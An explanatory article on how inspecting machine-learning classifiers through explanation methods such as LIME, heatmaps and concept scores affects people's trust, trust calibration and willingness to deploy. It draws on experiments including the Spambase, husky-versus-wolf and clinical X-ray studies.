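# How inspecting a machine-learning classifier changes people's trust in it and their willingness to deploy it

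## What inspection, trust and calibration mean

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input to one of a set of categories, such as an email to spam or wanted mail, or a skin lesion to benign or malignant. In machine learning, a developer gathers examples that people have already categorized and uses a training procedure to adjust the model until it gets most of them right, rather than writing the sorting rule by hand. Whoever then decides whether to put the classifier into use can go by its accuracy alone, which is the share of cases it sorts correctly, or can also inspect what information it uses and how. Researchers in human–computer interaction study how this inspection affects people's judgement, and they borrow much of their vocabulary from older work on autopilots and other automation. In their research, "trust", "confidence" and "calibration" have narrower meanings than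 in ordinary speech.

### A spam filter and its accuracy

*Spambase* (1999), a public data set from the machine-learning repository of the University of California, Irvine, contains 4,601 emails, each labelled spam or not spam. It describes each email by 57 features, which are pieces of information that a classifier uses. Forty-eight of them give the frequency of a particular word or number, and the rest measure certain characters and runs of capital letters. Classifiers typically misclassify about 7% of the emails.

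The word "george" and the telephone area code 650 are signs of wanted mail in this collection because of whose mail it contains. One of the four people who donated the data is George Forman. "George" is a good clue in a filter for those same people's inboxes, but in a filter for the general public it is a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data but not in real use. UCI notes that anyone who wants a general filter would have to hide such clues or collect far more varied mail.

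Test accuracy does not reveal this. Developers usually train a model on part of their labelled data and measure its accuracy on the rest, which exposes a model that has merely memorised its training examples. But the test emails come from the same inboxes as the training emails, so "george" predicts their labels just as well.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was 94.0% accurate on held-back messages but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same subjects, where guessing would give 50%. One of its clues was the word "Posting" from the message headers, which appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. When the researchers removed many such features by hand and trained again, accuracy fell to 88.6% on held-back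 messages but rose to 69.0% on web pages. Anyone choosing between the two classifiers by test accuracy would have picked the one that did worse on web pages. The spurious features do not account for the whole drop in accuracy from messages to web pages, since web pages differ from newsgroup messages in other ways too, and even the cleaned classifier lost almost 20 points.

Computer scientists often speak of classifiers that rely on shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adopts the description of a shortcut as an unintended solution that still does well on the training data. The usual example is a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. According to *ShortcutProbe* (2025), it is hard to determine whether a high-scoring model is robust or "right for the wrong reasons". This difficulty is the main argument for looking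 beyond accuracy.

One way to inspect a classifier is to read an explanation, which is an account of which features drove a prediction or drive the classifier overall. A separate method usually produces it. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate their method, LIME, with a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. To explain how a classifier labelled an email, LIME makes many copies with words deleted at random, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most influence to the copies closest to the original. The words with the largest weights become the explanation.

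Those weights come from a simpler model that stands in for the classifier, so an explanation can misdescribe the classifier. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the classifier uses. One test of LIME used classifiers that relied on at most ten features for any prediction, so the features were known, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. Large neural networks have no such known set of features to check an explanation against.

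### Levels of inspection

Depth of inspection is how far a person looks beyond accuracy figures. The table below lists six levels and what happens to "george" at each.

| Level | What the person looks at | How "george" would show |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figures | The share of held-back emails that the filter sorts correctly | It does not show; it raises the score |
| Single predictions | Particular emails and the filter's verdicts | As odd mistakes with no visible cause |
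| Explanations of single predictions | The words that pushed one email towards or away from spam | On the list for emails that contain it |
| Overall feature importance | A ranking of features across many emails | High in the ranking, if it matters often |
| Free querying | Verdicts on emails that the person writes or alters | Adding the word to a plain advertisement changes the verdict |
| Internals and training data | The filter's weights or rules, and the origin of the mail | As a heavy weight, and as a donor's first name |

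The levels of inspection are ordered by how much of the classifier they show, but a deeper level isn't necessarily better at revealing a given fault. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature that matters little overall may decide a few important cases, so a ranking of features across thousands of emails can hide what a single explanation would have shown. The form of an explanation also limits what it can express. LIME explains an image by highlighting patches of it, and no set of patches can express the rule "sepia-toned pictures are retro". Since nobody reads thousands of explanations, the same researchers wrote a procedure that picks a few that together cover the most important features, which gives a view between single explanations and an overall ranking.

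The levels also supply different kinds of information. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, whose definitions later work still uses, distinguishes performance (what the automation does), process (how it operates) and purpose (why it was built). Accuracy figures, single predictions and free queries provide information about performance, while explanations, feature rankings and internal rules provide information about process. A deployment decision depends on future performance, so anyone who inspects the process must still infer performance from it. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, observe that users have to make this inference themselves and differ in the knowledge it requires. For example, seeing "george" near the top of a feature ranking helps only a user who wonders whose mail it was.

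### Trust, deployment willingness and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They place it in a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Researchers studying classifiers measure different points in this chain. Stated confidence is how much a person says they trust the classifier, or how accurate they say they think it is. Deployment willingness is whether the person says the classifier should be used, which is closer to an intention. Reliance is behaviour, and is measured by whether the person follows or overrules the classifier's output.

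A person's trust in a classifier, willingness to deploy it and actual use of it can reasonably differ. An operator may trust a system but lack the time to switch it on, as Lee and See note, or may doubt it but have no alternative. Willingness to deploy depends on how serious errors are as well as how common they are. In spam filtering, marking good mail as junk is much worse than letting spam through, and a filter that never marked good mail as junk on the *Spambase* emails would let through 20 to 25% of the spam. Two people could agree on every accuracy figure and still disagree about whether to install that filter. Someone who approves of the filter may also, without contradiction, move a message out of the junk folder, because trusting a model and trusting one of its predictions are separate judgements.

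*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation (.425) between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. Stated reliance therefore accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour, so a study that reports only a rise in stated confidence leaves it largely unclear whether people's decisions changed.

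"Calibration" can describe a classifier's scores or a person's trust in the classifier. Many classifiers attach a probability to each prediction, and these scores are well calibrated if, among the emails given an 80% chance of being spam, about 80% are spam. Trust calibration is the degree to which a person's trust matches the classifier's actual reliability. A user's trust may be poorly calibrated even when the scores are excellent, because the user ignores them, or well calibrated when the scores are inflated, because the user has learned from experience to discount them. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by showing participants a skin-lesion model's scores and separately asking how much they trusted each prediction.

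### Three measures of trust calibration

The most direct measure of calibration is the gap between the accuracy a person estimates and the accuracy the classifier achieves in use. A reader who saw the newsgroup classifier's 94.0% test score and expected the same on web pages would overestimate its accuracy by 36.7 points, a case of overtrust. Averaging the gap across classifiers can hide errors. If one classifier is right 90% of the time and another 60%, a person who guesses 75% for both has an average gap of zero because the errors cancel, but has not told the two apart. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability.

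Discrimination measures how well people distinguish sound classifiers, which keep working outside the test data, from flawed ones when deciding what to deploy. It is the acceptance rate for sound classifiers minus the acceptance rate for flawed ones. If people accept 90% of sound classifiers and 30% of flawed ones, discrimination is 60 points. If they accept both at the same rate, it is zero, however high or low that rate is. Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed 96 studies of trust calibration and found that the most common method was a similar one, which compares trust ratings for more and less reliable systems. Because discrimination is relative, it doesn't show how many flawed classifiers people accept. People who accept 95% of sound classifiers and 70% of flawed ones discriminate by 25 points but still accept most of the flawed ones, so the two acceptance rates should appear next to the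 difference.

For everyday use of a classifier, researchers look at single predictions and count how often people follow right ones and overrule wrong ones. A simple count has a hole in it: a person who would have given the right answer anyway also seems to "follow" the advice. Most of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed therefore ask participants for a judgement before the advice and again after it. Two ratios then use only the cases where advice could change the result. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives their formulas, which come from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

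- Relative AI reliance = cases where the person was wrong, the advice was right and the person switched, divided by all cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance = cases where the person was right, the advice was wrong and the person held firm, divided by all cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong.

If a person sorting emails starts out wrong on 20 that the filter gets right, and corrects 15 of them, relative AI reliance is 0.75. If the same person starts out right on 5 that the filter gets wrong, and sticks to 2 of those answers, relative self-reliance is 0.4. Ideally both would equal 1. Wischnewski and colleagues caution against inferring trust from behaviour, since people may follow advice merely to save effort.

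All three measures need a known right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that many real decisions have none, and that the standard of comparison may change while people use the system. This objection largely doesn't apply to experiments on classifiers, because the researchers have the correct labels and often introduce the flaw themselves. A hospital or bank deciding whether to deploy a classifier has less information, because it needs to know how accurate the classifier will be on future cases.

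### How confidence can rise while discrimination falls

People may accept more classifiers after inspecting them, yet become worse at telling sound ones from flawed ones. In an invented example, people accept 60% of sound classifiers and 40% of flawed ones before inspection, and 80% of sound ones and 70% of flawed ones after it. Acceptance rises for both, and people would probably report higher confidence on a questionnaire, but discrimination, the gap between the two acceptance rates, falls from 20 percentage points to 10.

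Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements, distinguishes sensitivity, the ability to tell signal from noise, from the response criterion, the threshold for answering yes (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019). Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the two acceptance rates after each is converted to a position on the normal curve. Here it falls from 0.51 to 0.32, while the criterion moves towards yes. If people had only become more lenient, with sensitivity unchanged, a rise to 80% for sound classifiers would have come with a rise to about 63% for flawed ones. Acceptance of flawed classifiers was seven points higher than that because people had become worse at telling the two apart.

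Suppose further that 70% of the classifiers on offer are sound. Inspection then raises the share of correct decisions from 60% to 65%, because it leads people to accept more classifiers and most of those on offer are sound. It also raises the share of accepted classifiers that are flawed, from 22% to 27%. Whether inspection has "improved decisions" depends on which of these measures a study reports.

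*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with a written explanation for each. People shown the most detailed display followed correct advice more often than those shown the simplest (77.4% against 67.8%), but they overruled wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). The gap between how often people accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice therefore barely changed, from 11.6 points with the simplest display to 12.8 with the most detailed. Correct decisions still rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, because the advice was mostly right. The evidence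 that people followed correct advice more often is firm. The evidence that they overruled wrong advice less often is weaker, because the difference was not statistically significant across the four versions of the display, though it was when the researchers isolated the effect of showing the separate verdicts.

### How far a clean inspection should move confidence

Measures of calibration compare trust with reliability after the fact. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a benchmark for the inspection itself. It needs three numbers: the share of classifiers that are sound, the share of flawed ones that inspection catches, and the share of sound ones that it wrongly flags. If an inspection turns up nothing, then

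P(sound | clean) = P(sound) × P(clean | sound) ÷ [P(sound) × P(clean | sound) + P(flawed) × P(clean | flawed)].

Suppose 30% of classifiers are flawed, and inspection catches 20% of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Out of 100 classifiers, 63 of the 70 sound ones and 24 of the 30 flawed ones pass. A clean result therefore justifies raising confidence that a classifier is sound from 70% to about 72% (63 out of 87).

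| Flawed classifiers caught | Chance of soundness after a clean result | Chance of soundness after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 70% |
| 20% | 72% | 54% |
| 80% | 91% | 23% |

At a catch rate of 10%, inspection flags sound and flawed classifiers equally often, so its results carry no information. Below 10%, a clean result should slightly lower confidence in the classifier. The formula does not include the amount of detail shown, so even a long inspection should barely change anyone's confidence if it would have looked much the same for a flawed classifier.

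The rule also constrains average confidence. With a catch rate of 20%, 87 inspections in 100 come back clean and 13 raise a flag. The weighted average of the two resulting probabilities is exactly 70%, the same as before inspection, and this average stays the same for any catch rate. So if inspection raises people's average confidence across a representative mix of sound and flawed classifiers, either they were too pessimistic at the start or they inferred more from the inspection than it justified.

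The decision to deploy a classifier also depends on how much harm a flawed one would do. If deploying a flawed classifier does three times as much harm as deploying a sound one does good, deployment is worthwhile only when the chance that the classifier is sound exceeds 75%. A 70% chance is therefore too low. A clean result from the inspection that catches 20% of flawed classifiers doesn't raise the chance above 75%, but a clean result from the one that catches 80% does.

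Benk and Sokol doubt that benchmarks of this type apply far beyond the laboratory, because the benchmarks assume that someone has already fixed the decision's options, outcomes and values. In practice, people who inspect a classifier also seldom know their own catch rate, so a clean result looks the same to them whether that rate is 20% or 80%.

Repeating a weak inspection helps less than it may seem to. A clean result multiplies the odds that the classifier is sound by 1.125 when the catch rate is 20% and by 4.5 when it is 80%. Matching one clean result from the stronger inspection would therefore take thirteen from the weaker one, even if each had an independent chance of finding the flaw. Thirteen explanations from a single method are not independent in this way, because they will all miss any flaw that the method cannot express.

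## The view that inspection exposes bad classifiers

The best-known argument for looking past accuracy comes from the 2016 paper in which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME. They argue that practitioners tend to overestimate their models' accuracy, and that an explanation lets people use their knowledge of the subject to judge whether a prediction rests on sensible features. In one of their examples, the patient's ID number strongly predicted the label in both the training and test data. This would be very hard to notice from the records and predictions alone. An explanation would list the ID number among the reasons for a prediction, and a doctor would know that it cannot be a valid reason.

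For inspection to work this way, the explanation has to show the bad feature, and the reader has to recognise it as bad and reject the classifier because of it. The view does not predict that trust will always fall. When Google's Inception network labelled a picture of an acoustic guitar as an electric one, LIME highlighted the fretboard, and the researchers thought this should increase trust because the mistake was reasonable. In the terms of the previous section, the view predicts better discrimination: people who inspect classifiers should reject more of the flawed ones and still accept the sound ones.

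### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME needs no access to a classifier's internals, only the ability to run it. It explains one prediction at a time, in four steps.

1. It describes the case in terms that a person can read. A text becomes a list of words, each present (1) or absent (0). An image becomes a set of patches of similar pixels, each visible or greyed out. The classifier itself may use features that nobody could read.
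2. It perturbs the case, removing random words or patches from thousands of copies, and records the classifier's probability for each.
3. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between copy and original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. It fits a small linear model to the weighted results. A regression method called lasso, which pushes most weights to zero, picks at most K words, and ordinary least squares then sets their weights.

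The objective function puts these steps into one line. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f is the classifier, z is a perturbed copy, z′ is the same copy written as ones and zeros, and π(z) is its closeness weight. L is therefore the squared difference between the outputs of the simple model and the classifier, with close copies counting most. Ω penalizes complexity. For text, it is zero up to K words and infinite beyond that, so an explanation can have at most K words.

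Suppose a filter gives an email containing "free" and "george" a 30% chance of being spam. The chance is 80% without "george", 10% without "free", and 60% without either. Removing "george" adds 50 points whether or not "free" is there, and removing "free" subtracts 20 points whether or not "george" is there, so a linear model fits all four versions exactly. The explanation gives "george" a weight of −0.50 and "free" a weight of +0.20. A linear model seldom fits a real classifier this well. If the effect of one word depends heavily on the others, even among close copies of the email, no short linear model will be faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the copies and showing the user that figure too.

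### How the submodular pick chooses cases

The submodular pick is the procedure that selects a few explanations to represent the whole classifier. It first explains every case and puts the results into a table W, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. The importance of feature j is the square root of its total weight across all cases:

I(j) = √(Σ |W(i, j)|), summed over the cases i.

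The coverage of a set of cases is the sum of I(j) over every feature that appears in at least one of their explanations. The procedure starts with the case with the highest coverage, then repeatedly adds the case that raises coverage most, until it reaches the number of cases the person is willing to read.

Suppose "free" has an importance of 3, "george" 2 and "meeting" 1. The procedure first picks an email whose explanation contains "free" and "george", which scores 5. A second email with the same two words would add nothing, so the procedure prefers one with "meeting", which adds 1. Because coverage has these diminishing returns, a property called submodularity, picking emails one at a time in this way is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

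The choice of cases matters because readers can only object to features that appear in the cases they see. The header word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the newsgroup training messages, so a random sample of six would include it about 77% of the time. For a feature present in 1% of messages, the chance is about 6%. The submodular pick improves on random choice for common features, but it ranks features by their total weight over all cases, so it may still leave out a rare one.

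Ribeiro and colleagues first tested the procedure on simulated users. They added ten artificial features to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 20% of one class and 10% of the other, but in the test data it was equally common in both. They then trained pairs of classifiers whose validation accuracy was almost identical but whose test accuracy differed by at least five points. The simulated user read a few explanations, discounted every artificial feature that appeared in them, and chose the classifier with fewer suspect predictions. LIME with the submodular pick led to the right choice more often than any alternative. This is good evidence that the explanations reveal spurious features, but not that people recognise them, because the simulated user knew from the start which features were artificial.

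### The husky and wolf experiment

In the most often cited experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labeled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

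Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course looked at ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. Eight were right. In the other two, the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. Three independent readers judged, by majority, whether each student had mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature, and the number who had rose from 12 to 25.

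The fall in trust is probably real despite the small sample. If nobody moved from distrust to trust, seven students moved the other way, and chance would produce such a one-sided result about once in 64 tries. But the students never judged a sound classifier, so the experiment does not show whether inspection made them better at spotting bad classifiers or less trusting of classifiers in general. If they had also judged a sound classifier, and the number accepting it had dropped from 24 to 17, seven fewer students would have accepted each classifier, and discrimination would have been 52 points both before and after inspection. Applying the Bayes benchmark also requires knowing how often inspection wrongly flags sound classifiers, which nobody measured here.

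The students' answers may have changed for reasons other than LIME's explanations. They answered the same questions before and after seeing the snow highlighted, and some may have taken the repetition as a hint. No comparison group looked at the ten predictions a second time without explanations, so the study can't separate the effect of a second look from the effect of LIME. Both of the classifier's mistakes pointed to the snow, so the photographs alone revealed much of the problem, and 17 of the 27 students distrusted the classifier before they had seen any explanation. *Two4Two* (2021) lists the LIME paper among many human studies that show a method can work but don't compare it with something simpler, such as looking at example predictions.

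In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) added the missing comparison groups, but they tested understanding rather than trust. They recreated the husky and wolf task and divided 242 people among eight groups. One group saw only the classifier's predictions. Another saw heatmaps that marked the eye-catching parts of each picture and were unrelated to the classifier. The other six each saw heatmaps from a different explanation method (LIME was not among them). Participants studied five images at a time, then predicted the classifier's answers on seven new ones without explanations. The classifier was wrong on half of the images, so participants couldn't predict its answers just by telling wolves from huskies.

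After three rounds, people who had seen only the classifier's predictions correctly anticipated its output 62.9% of the time, and people who had seen the irrelevant heatmaps did so 61.4% of the time. People who had seen heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that most affect the output, were correct 84.1% of the time. Two other methods also beat predictions alone by a statistically reliable margin, and three did not. So a good heatmap teaches people that a classifier relies on snow. The irrelevant heatmaps did not help, so an extra picture holding people's attention can't explain the gain.

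None of the six methods helped when the classifier had a harder task, distinguishing kit foxes from red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image a classifier uses, but not which feature of that part. Highlighted snow behind a wolf is easy to interpret, but a highlighted ear could mean that the classifier uses the ear's shape, size or colour.

### Choosing between two classifiers, and repairing one

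Two experiments on text avoid some of the weaknesses of the husky study. In the first, Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion which of the two newsgroup classifiers from the previous section would perform better in the real world. The cleaned classifier was less accurate than the other on held-back messages but more accurate on web pages. Each worker saw six messages, with up to six words of explanation for each classifier side by side. The researchers compared LIME with a cruder method, which removes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes. They also compared the submodular pick with random choice of messages, using 100 workers for each of the four combinations. Workers were good at finding the better classifier in all four. They did much better with the submodular pick than with random choice, and LIME beat the cruder method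 in both cases.

This partly answers the main objection to the husky study. General suspicion does not help anyone choose between two classifiers, because a worker who distrusted both would have to guess and would be right half the time. The workers must therefore have told the two apart.

A forced choice is easier than most deployment decisions. The workers knew that one classifier was better and could compare the two, whereas a hospital may have only one candidate and no reason to suspect it. The workers also did not say whether they would deploy either classifier, and the better one was wrong on almost a third of the web pages. No group chose from predictions alone. For evidence on how people judge from predictions alone, the researchers rely on an earlier study, in which people looked at many mistakes made on the same newsgroup data and failed to notice the data's serious problems.

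The clues were also easy. "Posting", "Host" and "Re" have no connection with Christianity or atheism, so a worker could reject them on general knowledge. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) warns that participants in tests of explanations may fall back on what they already believe. That helped the workers here because their beliefs were right, but it would mislead them about a spurious feature that looks plausible. Even without the headers, the newsgroup classifier picked up the names of prolific posters. If one of the atheists had been a man named Christian, few readers would have questioned a large weight on the name, though they would have questioned why it counted towards atheism.

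In the word-removal experiment, workers saw explanations only from the worse classifier and marked the words it should not use. Ten people began, each reading ten messages with ten words shown for each, and the researchers retrained a separate classifier without the words each person had marked. Five new people then repeated the task on each of those ten classifiers, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose each round, although the workers did not know the web pages existed. Three people in sequence, one from each round, spent just under 11 minutes in total. With the submodular pick, they removed about 200 words on average, and at least half of the workers agreed on 174 of them.

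People without training in machine learning can therefore recognise features that do not belong, at least when the features are words and the subject is familiar. But the participants were instructed to look for such words, and none of them had to decide whether the classifier was fit for use.

### How explanations help an auditor who has a suspicion

Inspection also has theoretical support. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) ask how much explanations reduce the number of queries an auditor needs to make to a classifier. In their setting, a company keeps its classifier secret but runs it on any input the auditor sends and returns the prediction with an explanation. The auditor wants to know whether the classifier is sensitive to a particular feature, such as pen marks on an X-ray or the postcode on a loan application. The classifier is sensitive to a feature if two inputs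 that differ only in that feature can receive different predictions.

Without explanations, the auditor can test such pairs at random. If the feature changes the prediction in 1% of pairs, the auditor must test about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one where it does. In general, the number of tests needed is proportional to (1/ε) × log(1/δ), where ε is the smallest share of prediction-changing pairs worth catching and δ is the acceptable risk of finding none.

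One query can be enough to show which features a linear classifier uses, if it returns a counterfactual explanation, which is the nearest input that would receive the opposite classification. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The inputs whose total equals the threshold form a flat boundary. The shortest path to that boundary is at right angles to it, and the weights give that direction, so the difference between an input and its counterfactual is proportional to the weights. For example, an email classifier uses the frequency of "george" if and only if that frequency differs between an email and its counterfactual.

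Other explanations save less. An anchor describes a region around the input in which the prediction stays the same. In the worst case it tells the auditor nothing new, although typical anchors more than halved the number of queries on a data set about income. For a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of tests, the explanation is the path that a case took through the tree. The theoretical worst case grows with the size of the tree, but the averages were far lower:

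| Data and tree depth | Feature under suspicion | Queries with explanations | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 9 levels | Gender | 11 | 248 |
| Land cover, 9 levels | Wilderness area | 2 | 13 |
| Credit default, 15 levels | Sex | 54 | 905 |

These savings depend on the company answering honestly. If it answers using a different classifier, the auditor cannot detect this. If it gives true predictions but false explanations, checking an anchor can take more queries than random testing, and the auditor is better off ignoring the explanations. The auditor in *XAudit* is also an algorithm that draws the correct conclusion from every explanation. Most importantly, it has to know which feature to ask about, and a person examining an unfamiliar classifier often has no particular feature in mind.

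### Whether people find faults that nobody mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe an engineer who receives a classifier for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays without being told that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image. To test whether explanations would alert her, they planted spurious signals in training images: a text tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as flawed if adding the signal switched more than 85% of other images to the associated class, and as sound if it switched fewer than 10%.

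They first compared heatmaps by computer, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. For hand X-rays with a tag, heatmaps from flawed classifiers matched the tag's location fairly well, with average scores between 0.65 and 0.81 depending on the method. For the blurred background, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.21. The heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag when the classifier did not use it, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. By the Bayes benchmark, these false alarms make a highlighted tag much weaker evidence that a classifier is flawed.

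They then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and asked how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told some participants in advance about possible spurious signals. Unlike the husky study, this one included classifiers that worked properly and a group that saw only predictions. The table gives the median answers.

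| What participants saw | Sound, no warning | Flawed, no warning | Sound, warning | Flawed, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV was the only method that led people to reject the flawed classifier, and that it did so only when they were given a warning. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept someone has chosen, such as "striped" or "hospital tag", so it can reveal that a classifier relies on tags only if someone thinks to test for them.

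The median ratings support inspection slightly more than this conclusion does. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores gave the flawed classifier a median rating one point below the sound one, while people who saw only predictions gave the two the same median rating. Inspection seems to have made people more hesitant about the flawed classifier, but not enough to reject it. A one-point difference is weak evidence, though, because a median on a five-point scale is a coarse measure.

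The dispute about unknown faults is partly about what to measure. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanation methods when the spurious signal is unknown, and argues that some of these methods may be effective after all. If so, explanations sometimes contain the necessary information, but a score of this kind does not show whether a person would notice it.

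In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a larger experiment in JAMA on classifiers that rely on shortcuts. Such classifiers are common in safety-critical medical tasks, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed real cases of acute respiratory failure. Possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. On their own, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. They then saw a classifier's ratings as well. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them also saw explanations, in the form of heatmaps laid over the chest X-rays, and 231 did not.

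Some of the classifiers were reasonably accurate, and others had a planted bias, such as rating pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The accurate classifiers raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The biased classifiers lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Explanations did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy, even though the heatmaps plainly highlighted irrelevant areas outside the lungs, such as bones whose low density is a sign of age.

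Here the explanation showed the bad feature and the inspectors were experts in the subject, as the argument for inspection requires. One likely reason inspection still failed is the one Colin and colleagues give for the foxes. A clinician who sees a bright patch over the spine has to work out, during a diagnosis, that the classifier is estimating the patient's age. The clinicians also judged one patient at a time, and a bias towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients is much easier to see across fifty patients than in one. The experiment measured reliance rather than willingness to deploy, so it does not show whether the same clinicians would have approved the classifier after a longer look.

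### Noticing a fault and rejecting the classifier

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) examined subtler faults than reliance on snow in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* They generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. Their classifier was 96.7% accurate and relied mainly on the legs, but also on the animal's colour and, to a smaller extent, the shape of the blocks. Changing only the colour reversed about 7% of its predictions, while changing only the legs reversed 42%.

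The researchers divided 240 people into three groups and asked them which attributes mattered to the classifier. The first group saw 50 pictures arranged by how certain the classifier was, with no explanation. The second group saw automatically discovered concepts and did worse than the first. The third group saw counterfactuals, in which the picture changes gradually until the verdict flips. They did about as well as the first group overall and identified some attributes more accurately.

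This seems to conflict with the husky results of Colin and colleagues, where heatmaps clearly beat predictions alone. But the comparison group in the animal study saw 50 sorted pictures on one screen, which makes a pattern much easier to see than viewing five at a time. The faults in that study were also less obvious, and the explanation methods were different. Together, the two studies suggest that an explanation helps most when the fault is obvious and the alternative is a handful of unsorted predictions, as in the original husky experiment.

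Sixt and colleagues considered asking people whether the classifier was fit for deployment but decided against it. In their pilot studies, people judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. This conflicts with the 2016 argument, which assumes that people who recognise a bad feature will reject the model. Accepting a biased model can be reasonable, because a classifier that occasionally relies on colour may still sort imaginary animals well enough. Counting how many people spot a fault therefore cannot show how many would stop the deployment.

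Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) studied a fault with more obvious moral weight in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. They built a model that predicts that every Black man who graduates from law school will fail the bar exam and that every other graduate will pass. Because most candidates in the data passed, the model is 93.7% accurate, slightly less than the 94.8% it would reach by predicting that everyone passes. Eighty-three people used the model to help them judge eight candidates. One group saw little more than each candidate's profile and the model's prediction. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third also saw charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates.

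In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other two groups. Nobody in any group worked out the rule, and only three people came close to part of it. The added information was true but useless for finding the rule, because the researchers had deliberately left out the feature importance scores, which would have put race and gender at the top. So the result is not evidence against explanations that name the features a classifier uses. It does show that people discover little for themselves, even about a two-part rule, when the display does not point to it.

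### Letting software look for suspects

If people are good at confirming a suspicion but poor at forming one, software could supply the suspicions. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that does this for image classifiers. The agent writes several hypotheses about what a classifier relies on, codes an experiment to test them and analyzes the results. It repeats the process until it is confident enough to report a finding, such as that a dog classifier prefers white dogs.

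For text, *UNMASK* (2026) screens a list of candidate cues with a statistical test. It takes the examples in which a cue is present but the true label contradicts it, measures how often the classifier gives the label that goes with the cue, and compares this with the rate when the cue is absent. Suppose a spam filter lets through 30 of 100 spam emails that contain "george", but only 70 of 1,000 that do not. The rates are 30% and 7%, a gap far too large to be chance, so "george" moves on to the next stage, where the program tests altered versions of the texts. The screening relies on mistakes the classifier already makes on the training data, so it has few examples to count if the cue almost never appears in texts whose true label contradicts it.

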